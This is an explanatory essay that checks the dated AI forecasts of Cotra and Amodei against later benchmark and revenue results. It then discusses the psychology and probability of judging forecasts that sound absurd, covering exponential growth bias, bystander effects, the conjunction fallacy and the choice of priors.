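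METR's November update put GPT-6 Astra at about 40 hours. This is 0.7 doublings above Cotra's January median and 1.3 doublings below her March guess, so the forecast she retracted has been the better of the two so far. The result is also at about the upper end of her original range. A newer model could still change the comparison before the year ends. The episode shows that even a forecaster who understands the data well and works where they are produced can easily overreact to a single noisy measurement.

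Her revenue forecast also looks too low. She expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $110 billion a year in December, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached about $105 billion by August. The year before, she overestimated most test scores but underestimated revenue, predicting $17 billion when the result was $30.5 billion. Those errors run opposite to the usual complaint that forecasters confuse test scores with usefulness.

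Cotra had also listed ten tasks, five that AI would probably be able to do by the end of 2026 and five that it probably would not. She reviewed the list in August 2026 on Planned Obsolescence. By then, several AI systems had solved every problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, and she considered AI's progress in mathematics well ahead of her expectations. AI was still far from being able to plan a wedding for 100 guests. She could not tell whether it could organize a child's birthday party without help.

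Overall, she thought AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. That estimate is tentative, because she left much of the scoring to two AI models, which gave different results for the birthday party, and she notes that she had chosen easily specified tasks, which favour AI. The contrast between mathematics and party planning is more informative than the average, because it matches the weakness METR found on messy, hard-to-score work.

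### Amodei's dates

Amodei has made several dated forecasts in interviews, and reports of them often drop his qualifications. In November 2024, he said on Lex Fridman's podcast that the best score on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, had risen from 3% or 4% to 50% in ten months, and that "in another year we'll probably be at 90%" (Fridman, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*).

The best score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was 81%. Amodei had the direction right but the rate somewhat too high, partly because some of the rise he extrapolated came from a change of test. The 50% was for the Verified version, an easier selection that OpenAI published in August 2024, so the 3% or 4% from the beginning of that year must have come from the original set.

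#### Ninety percent of the code

In March 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that it might be writing practically all of it in twelve. He said programmers would still have to decide what to build and whether a design was secure, and he thought AI would make them more productive until it learned to do those things too.

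He didn't say whose code he meant. The reading most favourable to him is that he meant Anthropic's. Seven months later he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several of its customers. When Benioff asked whether this meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, he replied that it was true of many teams, but not uniformly.

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, checked the claim against public statements and conversations with employees in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* It concluded that AI wrote about half of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared projects, and 90% on only a minority of teams. Counting throwaway scripts raised the share, but few people would understand the prediction that way. So the forecast had not come true by its deadline, and Amodei's first answer to Benioff was false.

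Redwood also estimated the size of the miss. If "three to six months" meant a 65% chance within six months, Amodei gave a 35% chance to what happened. Redwood's author, who had expected the prediction to fail, estimated that he would have won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei, meaning he would have given the outcome slightly more than twice that probability. One miss of this size is weak evidence about a forecaster's judgement. Redwood was more concerned that Amodei had not plainly admitted the miss.

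Amodei's twelve-month forecast did better than his six-month one. Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who runs the coding tool Claude Code, wrote in January 2026 that AI now produced "pretty much 100%" of the code at Anthropic. His post was an employee's claim rather than a measurement, and it didn't define what counts as code. On the forecast's first anniversary, the blog post *Claim Chowder* (Daring Fireball, 2026) judged that Amodei was not exactly right, but was wrong only "insofar as his remarks were too facile".

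A larger problem is that the share of code AI writes is a poor guide to its value or its effect on productivity. AI makes it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered to write before, which raises its share without adding much value. Redwood guessed that Anthropic's programmers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code. Anyone who took "90% of the code" to mean that programming would become ten times faster would have made an error of threshold, even if Amodei's date had been right.

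#### Powerful AI by 2026 or 2027

Amodei's largest forecast is the date of powerful AI, the "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He told Fridman that if you "just kind of eyeball the rate" of progress, you'd think it will arrive by 2026 or 2027. He added that in some possible worlds it doesn't happen for a hundred years.

In March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, with 70% or 80% confidence, that it would take another two, three or maybe four years. In the same month, his company, Anthropic, wrote to the US government that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The forecasts differ, since an AI that fitted the description and arrived in late 2028 would make Amodei's correct and Anthropic's wrong.

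Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made the company's forecast testable. Powerful AI, as Amodei describes it, should at least be able to do AI research with almost no human help and do most white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do any of this by the start of July 2027, Redwood will consider the forecast false. In late 2025, Redwood estimated a chance of about 6% that the forecast would come true.

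Anthropic had published no intermediate predictions, so Redwood derived some by working backwards from Anthropic's date of March 2027. It compressed the *AI 2027* timeline to 60% of its length, which required progress about 1.7 times as fast as in that scenario. The *AI 2027* team has since graded actual progress at 65% to 75% of the scenario's pace.

Redwood forecast that by September 2026, AI would usually succeed at engineering tasks that take a person many months. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is 40 hours on METR's cleaner tasks, or 20 hours after the halving Redwood suggested for work inside an AI company. Even if "many months" means only three, or about 500 working hours, AI was 4.6 doublings short. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is a delay of nearly a year and a half.

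Anthropic looks ahead of the same timeline on how fast its research engineers work. In Redwood's milestones, research engineers work almost three times as fast in June 2026 and five times as fast in September. Anthropic's staff reported larger gains, fourfold and later twelvefold, but these are self-reports, and METR found that the company's overall pace had only about doubled. By December 2026 nobody had shown an AI that could run AI research without people, so the "late 2026" forecast had failed and "early 2027" would require a sudden jump.

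In his February interview with Patel, Amodei said the underlying exponential had gone roughly as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". He also said he wasn't sure he would have predicted the specific direction coding took. A margin of a year or two would be small for a forecast about 2050, but it is nearly as long as the whole period of a two- or three-year forecast, and allowing it would make most of his missed forecasts count as correct.

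His critics have also revised their forecasts. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster at Redwood Research raised his probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He had been surprised by how well AI handled very large software projects whose results are easy to check. He expected AI to remain reliable only on much shorter tasks, those taking hours or days.

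## Whether sounding absurd counts against a forecast

Many people reject forecasts like Amodei's because the conclusion sounds absurd, without checking how earlier forecasts turned out. The absurdity heuristic is this quick rule of rejecting a claim that sounds absurd without examining the argument for it. It misleads people if a forecast sounds absurd only because they have misjudged a steep curve or because nobody around them looks worried. But it can also protect them from a persuasive argument with a mistake they can't find. Psychologists have run experiments relevant to both possibilities.

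### Guessing where a steep curve will go

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue short series of numbers by intuition. In one series, a pollution index stood at 3 in 1970 and rose to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over the next four years. At the same growth rate, the index would reach about 22,000 in 1979, but nine in ten participants guessed less than half of that.

Wagenaar and Timmers described the pattern in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978). If a series follows y = e^(bx), each step multiplies it by e^b. Participants guessed as if each step multiplied it by

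α × e^(β × b)

where α was 1 or slightly more and β was usually below 0.2. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, people see a doubling time five times longer than the real one. A quantity that doubles every 4 months then seems to double every 20, so after two years they expect it to have grown 2.3-fold when it has grown 64-fold. Showing people more of the series did not help. Falling series were easier. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, about a quarter of the people who worked with falling numbers continued them correctly.

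The 1975 study is weak evidence, however. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls it "seriously flawed" and criticizes researchers for citing it for decades without noticing. Psychologists also seem to prefer findings that human judgement is poor. An analysis of articles from 1972 to 1981, described by the Association for Psychological Science, found that researchers were almost six times as likely to cite articles reporting poor performance as those reporting good performance.

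Newer experiments still find the bias, though its size depends on how the experimenter presents the growth. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, participants guessed how many cases of a disease there would be after 30 days, starting from 974. One group got the growth rate as a daily percentage, and the other got it as a doubling time.

| Description of the growth | Median guess | Correct answer | Share of participants with the bias |
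|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day | 5,000 | 12,923 | 65% |
| Doubling every 8 days | 15,000 | 13,105 | 41% |
| 26% a day | 15,000 | 999,253 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | 256,000 | 997,376 | 67% |

The type of chart matters too. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people extended epidemic curves during the COVID-19 pandemic. Their underestimates were largest on linear axes when the epidemic was already advanced, while some predictions on logarithmic axes came close to the target.

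AI forecasters already use doubling times and logarithmic axes, and they calculate instead of guessing, so exponential growth bias can't explain why two people who have both done the arithmetic disagree. It may explain part of the public's surprise. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of spring 2026, the public's median forecasts implied only 1.4 doublings of the 80% time horizon between the end of 2026 and 2037. That looks like the bias, but someone who understood the curve and doubted it would continue could have given the same answer.

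*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments, run with Americans in the second half of March 2020, on whether correcting the bias changes what people want to do. In one, participants guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. In another, a three-sentence warning that cases double every three days made guesses more accurate and raised support for social distancing.

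In the remaining experiment, participants learned the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then predicted the number 15 days later. Half of them also had to estimate the number at three-day intervals along the way. Their final estimates were 173% higher than the other half's, and they were more willing to support a lockdown. Both groups had the same facts, so the group with the lower estimates hadn't worked out what those facts implied.

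This is the best experimental support for Amodei's remark that simple extrapolation leads to conclusions almost nobody believes. But the epidemic grew more slowly than the extrapolation predicted. The United States had about 200,000 known cases at the end of March, and doubling every three days would have brought that to 6.4 million by mid-April. The actual count was a little over 600,000, partly because people had started to keep their distance. Some psychologists think the habit of guessing low on steep curves is partly sensible, since most real growth slows down. Correct arithmetic shows what will happen if a trend continues, and people can then argue about whether it will.

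### Calm bystanders and detailed stories

Yudkowsky's *Bystander Apathy* summarizes an experiment from the late 1960s in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had people sit in a room while smoke came in. Of the participants who were alone, 75% left to report the smoke. When three participants sat together, somebody reported it in only 38% of the groups. When participants sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% reported it.

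If three people each had a 75% chance of acting and paid no attention to one another, somebody would report the smoke 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). The 38% is three groups out of eight, so it is imprecise, but far below 98%. Latané and Darley thought each person looked at the others to see whether the smoke was dangerous, saw calm faces, and stayed calm too.

Yudkowsky applied this to AI in a 2017 essay. People who privately wonder whether the forecasts are right see colleagues carrying on as usual and conclude that there is nothing to worry about, though the colleagues may have reached that conclusion the same way. A fire alarm would solve the problem by making it socially acceptable to react, but he expected no equivalent for AI.

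Bystanders are less passive than the smoke experiment suggests. Skeptoid, a podcast about popular myths, describes a study of video recordings of real public conflicts in three places. At least one bystander intervened about 90% of the time, and intervention was more likely when more people were present. But a fight is easy to recognize, whereas smoke under a door could be steam. AI forecasts resemble the smoke, because the signs are ambiguous and there is no single moment when people have to respond.

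Social cues can also make people too alarmed. Somebody who works at an AI company or reads forums about AI risk is surrounded by people who take short timelines for granted, and their agreement is weak evidence if they all persuaded one another. The experiment gives a reason to discount other people's alarm as much as their calm.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found a bias that makes strange forecasts too easy to believe. In an experiment published in 1983, they described to students a woman named Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination and social justice. Of 142 students, 85% thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. They were wrong, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, and adding a detail can never make a description more probable.

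Professionals made the same error about the future. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Adding the invasion gave the suspension a cause, which made it easier to imagine.

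The error is less common when people think in numbers of cases. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave the second group a higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% did.

People probably give too much credence to forecasts that tell a good story, and detailed scenarios such as *AI 2027* are exposed to this bias. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a chance of about 11%, even if a reader finds every page convincing. *AI 2027* did not claim that events would follow its script, and the general forecast can be right even if the story is wrong, because AI could become transformative in many other ways. The same bias applies to sceptics' detailed stories,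 such as one in which a chip shortage, then a fall in investment, then new regulation stops AI.

### Has crying "absurd" worked in the past?

Yudkowsky's main criticism of the absurdity heuristic, the habit of rejecting claims because they sound absurd, is his 2007 essay *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*. He accepts that the heuristic usually works, since most objects do not fall upward. But a helium balloon does rise, and someone who can calculate how fast should trust the calculation even if the result seems ridiculous. The same applies when good abstract evidence contradicts a familiar rule.

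He thinks the heuristic fails most badly over long periods, because everyday life changes too much in fifty years for familiarity to be a guide. In 1913, for example, prosecutors accused the radio pioneer Lee de Forest of fraud for telling investors that the human voice would soon cross the Atlantic. Deeper regularities last longer. Yudkowsky writes that none of the 20th century's astonishing events, as far as anyone knows, violated the conservation of energy, which physicists already knew in 1850. (A commenter pointed out that nuclear reactions did violate the 1850 version, and physicists saved the law by counting mass as energy.)

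He concludes that, over the last few centuries, calling things absurd has done "worse than maximum entropy", that is, worse than spreading probability evenly over the possible outcomes, which amounts to saying "I don't know".

Critics in the comments replied that people remember the absurd ideas that came true and forget the rest. One quoted Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but "they also laughed at Bozo the Clown". Another had read a list of predictions made in 1900 for the following century and thought perhaps half were about right.

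A scoring rule shows how strong Yudkowsky's claim is. A logarithmic score gives a penalty of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The penalty for answering 50% is always 1. The penalty for answering 1% is almost 0 if the event doesn't happen and 6.6 if it does. If someone dismisses many ideas at 1% and a tenth of them come true, the average penalty is 0.68, which is still better than 1. Answering 10% would have lowered it to 0.47. Dismissing ideas at 1% does worse than answering 50% only if more than about 15% of them come true.

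Nobody has collected a fair sample of ideas that people once called absurd, but 15% seems high for a list that would have to include every perpetual-motion machine and miracle cure. Yudkowsky's claim, as stated, is therefore probably false. A weaker version still holds, because people who say "absurd" often mean a chance far below 1%, and being wrong with that much confidence is a serious mistake. As one commenter noted, sounding odd can be some evidence against a claim, but it never justifies near-certainty that the claim is false.

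#### Experts who said it couldn't be done

Advocates of strange forecasts often cite eminent scientists who dismissed something shortly before it happened. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called getting power from atoms "moonshine". According to the philosopher Toby Ord, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning, after reading Rutherford's remarks. Yudkowsky adds that in 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years. He also cites Enrico Fermi, who gave 90% odds against a chain reaction in uranium three years before he ran one.

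One respondent to Ord and Yudkowsky argued that the Rutherford case is slightly weaker than it looks, because Rutherford's dismissal annoyed Szilard into working on the problem, which makes the timing less of a coincidence. A commenter countered that technology is even harder to predict if a confident denial can provoke someone into disproving it, and the respondent partly conceded.

How these cases were selected matters more than the dispute about Szilard's motives. People retell them because the experts were wrong, and seldom retell cases where a physicist was right to doubt an idea. Even Fermi's 90% confidence may not have been a mistake, since one in ten such judgements should turn out wrong. The cases still show that an expert's discouragement, even about their own project, can't justify complete confidence that something is far away.

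#### What "silly" can mean

When a Cambridge centre for studying threats to human survival was founded, newspapers ran pictures of red-eyed robots and headlines about a "Terminator centre". Anders Sandberg, a researcher then at Oxford, noticed this coverage and suggested that people judge ideas by a "silliness heuristic", which is broader than the absurdity heuristic because it includes reasons unrelated to whether an idea is true. An idea can seem silly because it contradicts common sense, but also because believing it would change nothing in a person's life, because low-status people believe it, or because discussing it would upset a community.

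Only the conflict with common sense is evidence about whether a forecast is true, and common sense is reliable mainly about things people have experienced. Someone who finds a forecast ridiculous can ask whether they would feel the same if a central bank had published it. If not, they are reacting to the forecaster. Sandberg thought some odd ideas don't deserve study, and gave the example of demon summoning, a danger so improbable that investigating it would waste money. The effort spent on an idea should depend on how likely it is at the start, how much it would matter, and how much later work a quick check could save.

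#### Every argument ends somewhere

Scott Alexander, in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, defends some use of absurdity by arguing that nobody can avoid it. He had made fun of a Saudi plan for a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland, and a reader objected that he hadn't given an argument. Alexander imagined supplying one, by calculating that the building would cost ten times its budget. That would assume that Saudi builders can't work ten times more cheaply than everyone else. He could check their past projects, but then he would be assuming that they had no secret construction technology. However far he went, he would eventually rely on something that he found too absurd to need disproving. (In this case his first reaction has held up. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that planners expected to finish 2.4 kilometres of the 170 by 2030.)

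People who extrapolate AI trends also dismiss some possibilities outright. Cotra's model leaves out meteor strikes without an argument, and Amodei dismisses the idea that AI would build Dyson spheres within nanoseconds. They differ from someone who dismisses AI forecasts at once in how far they reason before they stop. Alexander thinks it is fine to stop a debate at the first point everybody accepts, so "it would be too weird" is a poor reply to someone who has already heard that objection and still has an argument for the forecast. He admits that he has no good rule for when to stop while thinking alone.

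### Strangeness as a starting probability

Probability theory offers a way to count strangeness against a forecast without letting it decide the matter. A person starts with a prior, the probability they give a claim before looking at the specific evidence. They then ask how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, which is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' theorem combines the two:

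new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a claim sounds so odd that someone gives it 1 chance in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999. They then see evidence that is 50 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The new odds are 50 to 999, a probability of about 5%, which is still low because the starting probability was so low.

| Prior probability | Probability after the evidence |
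|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 34% |
| 1 in 10 | 85% |

Someone who starts at 1 in 1,000 and ends at 5% can still say that the claim is probably false, but they should take it more seriously than before. It is now about fifty times as likely, and a 5% chance of an upheaval as large as the industrial revolution is worth preparing for. Lowering the 5% because the claim still sounds odd would count the oddness twice, since it was already included in the prior.

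Clever people produce convincing arguments for false claims too, which limits an argument's likelihood ratio. If one false claim in 50 comes with an argument this good, hearing the argument can't raise the odds more than fiftyfold, even if every step looks certain to the person checking it. A second, equally strong argument would raise the odds by another factor of 50 and bring the probability in the example to 71%, but only if the two arguments couldn't share a mistake. Arguments based on METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index could share one.

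#### Which cases to compare with

The hard part is choosing the prior. The usual method is to find a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and use the frequency of the event in that set. Transformative AI fits into several reference classes, and they lead to very different priors.

One class contains changes in the whole economy as large as the agricultural and industrial revolutions. There have been two in about 10,000 years, which gives a chance of 1 in 500 for any decade. Another contains ambitious research goals that a field has pursued for a long time without success. AI researchers have worked on theirs for 70 years, since 1956. A rule that the mathematician Laplace proposed gives the chance of success in the next k years, after n years of failure, as

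k ÷ (n + k + 1)

For the next ten years this is 10/81, or about 12%. Suppose both people agree that the evidence is 50 times more likely if the forecast is true than if it is false. The person who started from economic revolutions then ends at 9%, and the one who started from research goals ends at 88%.

Neither reference class is obviously right. Economic revolutions match the forecast most closely, but for most of those 10,000 years nobody was doing organized research. Laplace's rule counts only the decades when people were trying to build AI, but it treats each year alike. Researchers in 2026 use vastly more computation than those of 1956. The rule also assumes from the start that success is possible. Sceptics might propose a third class, predictions that the world is about to be transformed, almost all of which have failed.

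Someone who can't decide which reference class to use should average the priors, and the average stays closer to the higher one than people expect. With 90% of the weight on economic revolutions and 10% on research goals, the prior is 1.4%, and the same evidence, with its factor of 50, raises it to 42%. To keep the answer low, a sceptic has to be very confident in the least favourable class or argue that the evidence is weaker. Arguing about the evidence is usually better, because people can examine it in detail, while arguments about reference classes rarely end.

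### Is this an improbably special time?

The philosopher William MacAskill gave the most careful argument for a very low prior on this century being the most influential ever, in his 2019 essay *Are We Living at the Most Influential Time in History?* Some people believe that it is, for instance because AI could permanently set the values that govern civilization. MacAskill points out that if civilization lasts for a million centuries, only one of them can be the most influential, so the chance that it is ours is one in a million before we look at the evidence.

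Evidence that is 50 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false would raise that probability to only 0.005%. MacAskill considered the available arguments for the claim much too weak to overcome such a low prior. He thought it more likely that people who believe they live at the decisive moment have made a mistake, since many people in the past believed the same about their own time.

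Ord and other critics replied that the million centuries should not all start with the same chance. Some decisive events can happen only once, such as human extinction or the permanent fixing of humanity's values. If these events are possible at all, they are more likely to happen early in a long history than at a random point in it. This changes the prior enormously. As an invented example, suppose that the nth century since farming began has a chance of being the most influential that is proportional to 1/n. We live in roughly the hundredth, so our century starts with a chance of about 1 in 1,400. The same evidence then raises that chance to over 3%, several hundred times the earlier result.

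Even if MacAskill's prior is right, it concerns when the most influential people live, not when transformative AI arrives. AI could drive an industrial revolution this century and still leave the most influential decisions to somebody in the year 3000. His argument therefore counts strongly against the claim that AI will soon settle the whole future, but much less against the claim that AI will soon change the economy. MacAskill seems to see no conflict, since he and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

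Karnofsky argues in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (2021) that no view of the future lets us live in an ordinary time. If people or their machines start to settle the galaxy this century, that is plainly wild. If it takes 100,000 years instead, we would still be among the very few who came first, because the galaxy will last for billions of years and we would live in the first thousandth of a percent of a ten-billion-year history. If it never happens, a species that went from farms to spacecraft in a few thousand years must either destroy itself or stop for good, although nothing in physics appears to prevent it from going on.

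Like his argument about steady growth in *This Can't Go On*, this one weakens the objection that a forecast must be wrong if it makes our time special, because on any view our time is already special in some way.

Karnofsky's argument doesn't establish which special thing will happen, or when. If all we knew was that the expansion would begin at some point in a 100,000-year period, the chance of it beginning this century would be 1 in 1,000, so someone could accept every step of the argument and still expect to live an uneventful life. He needs the separate evidence about AI to support an earlier date, and his argument only removes a reason for refusing to look at that evidence.

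### Uncertainty is not a reason to expect normality

Because AI forecasts are uncertain, critics often infer that people can go on expecting ordinary life. Alexander named this the safe uncertainty fallacy in 2023, in a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen had argued that nobody can foresee where a technology as important as AI will lead, just as nobody could foresee the effects of the printing press, and that society should go ahead. Alexander replied that if astronomers spotted an enormous alien starship on its way to Earth, nobody would conclude that everything was going to be fine just because they didn't know what it would do.

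He returned to the fallacy in 2026 when he reviewed Cotra's report for Astral Codex Ten. Many of her critics had found that her model could be wrong and concluded that they could ignore it. The model was wrong, but AI was moving faster than it predicted.

A forecaster who becomes less confident in a model gives more probability to both very early and very late dates. Suppose a forecaster's dates for transformative AI follow a bell curve centred on 2045 with a standard deviation of 10 years. The chance of arrival before 2030 is then 7%. If the forecaster decides the model is much less reliable and doubles the standard deviation to 20 years, that chance rises to 23%, and the chance of arrival after 2060 rises by the same amount.

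Cowen and other sceptics could make a better version of the argument. People who stop trusting a model should fall back on what they believed without it, and that may be a low prior. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years, and someone gives the model 40% weight and would otherwise say 5%. Their combined estimate is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5%, or 23%. Doubting the model more than halves the estimate but leaves it well above zero. To get close to zero, the sceptic has to distrust the model almost completely and also have strong independent reasons, beyond general uncertainty, to expect that transformative AI won't arrive in that time.

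### Finding out whether the argument is broken

When a forecast sounds absurd, it is most useful to find out which step makes it sound that way. If the strangeness comes from compounding, the Lammers experiments suggest that the error is more likely to be in the reader's intuition than in the forecast, and working through the doublings one at a time will usually remove the surprise. If it comes from the claim that a certain level on the curve corresponds to a certain event in the world, the intuition deserves more weight. Aschenbrenner's growth rates sounded more extreme than his comparison of models with schoolchildren, but they held up better.

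An absurd conclusion also counts more against a forecast when it contradicts a known limit than when it is only unprecedented. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would soon exceed the size of the world economy, whereas a forecast that machines will do most office work only predicts something that has never happened. Even an impossible result doesn't necessarily discredit the whole curve, because growth could speed up a great deal before a curve like Roodman's fails.

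A broken argument often gives the same answer whatever its inputs. The simplified curve behind *AI 2027* had this fault, since its starting point hardly affected the date. A reader can test for this by making the starting point much worse and seeing whether the date moves. Another test is to apply the argument to an earlier year. If the reasoning in a 2026 forecast would have worked equally well for Simon in 1965, it would have supported a forecast that turned out to be wrong.

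Alexander recommends asking why a claim has come up. If someone wonders for no reason whether a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, they can dismiss the idea. The Saudi skyscraper deserved some attention because a government had promised to spend $500 billion on it, and dismissing it meant explaining why a government would do that. Alexander's explanation was that the king had grand ambitions and his advisers were afraid to object. For AI, the obvious explanation is that companies profit from the excitement. This explains Amodei's forecasts better than those of Kokotajlo, who published his 2021 scenario before there was a boom to promote, or of researchers who have moved their dates earlier after betting against the companies' claims. Alexander warns that such explanations are easy to invent and often wrong.

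He also suggests tracking how often predictions come true. If things that someone gives a 1% chance happen a third of the time, that person is giving up on arguments too soon. A sceptic can check this by writing down every AI forecast they dismiss, with a probability and a deadline. Suppose they dismiss 50 unrelated forecasts at 1% each. If the 1% is accurate, three or more will come true in only about one in 70 such lists, so that result would be good evidence that they are too quick to dismiss forecasts as absurd. Enthusiasts can do the same with the forecasts they consider nearly certain.
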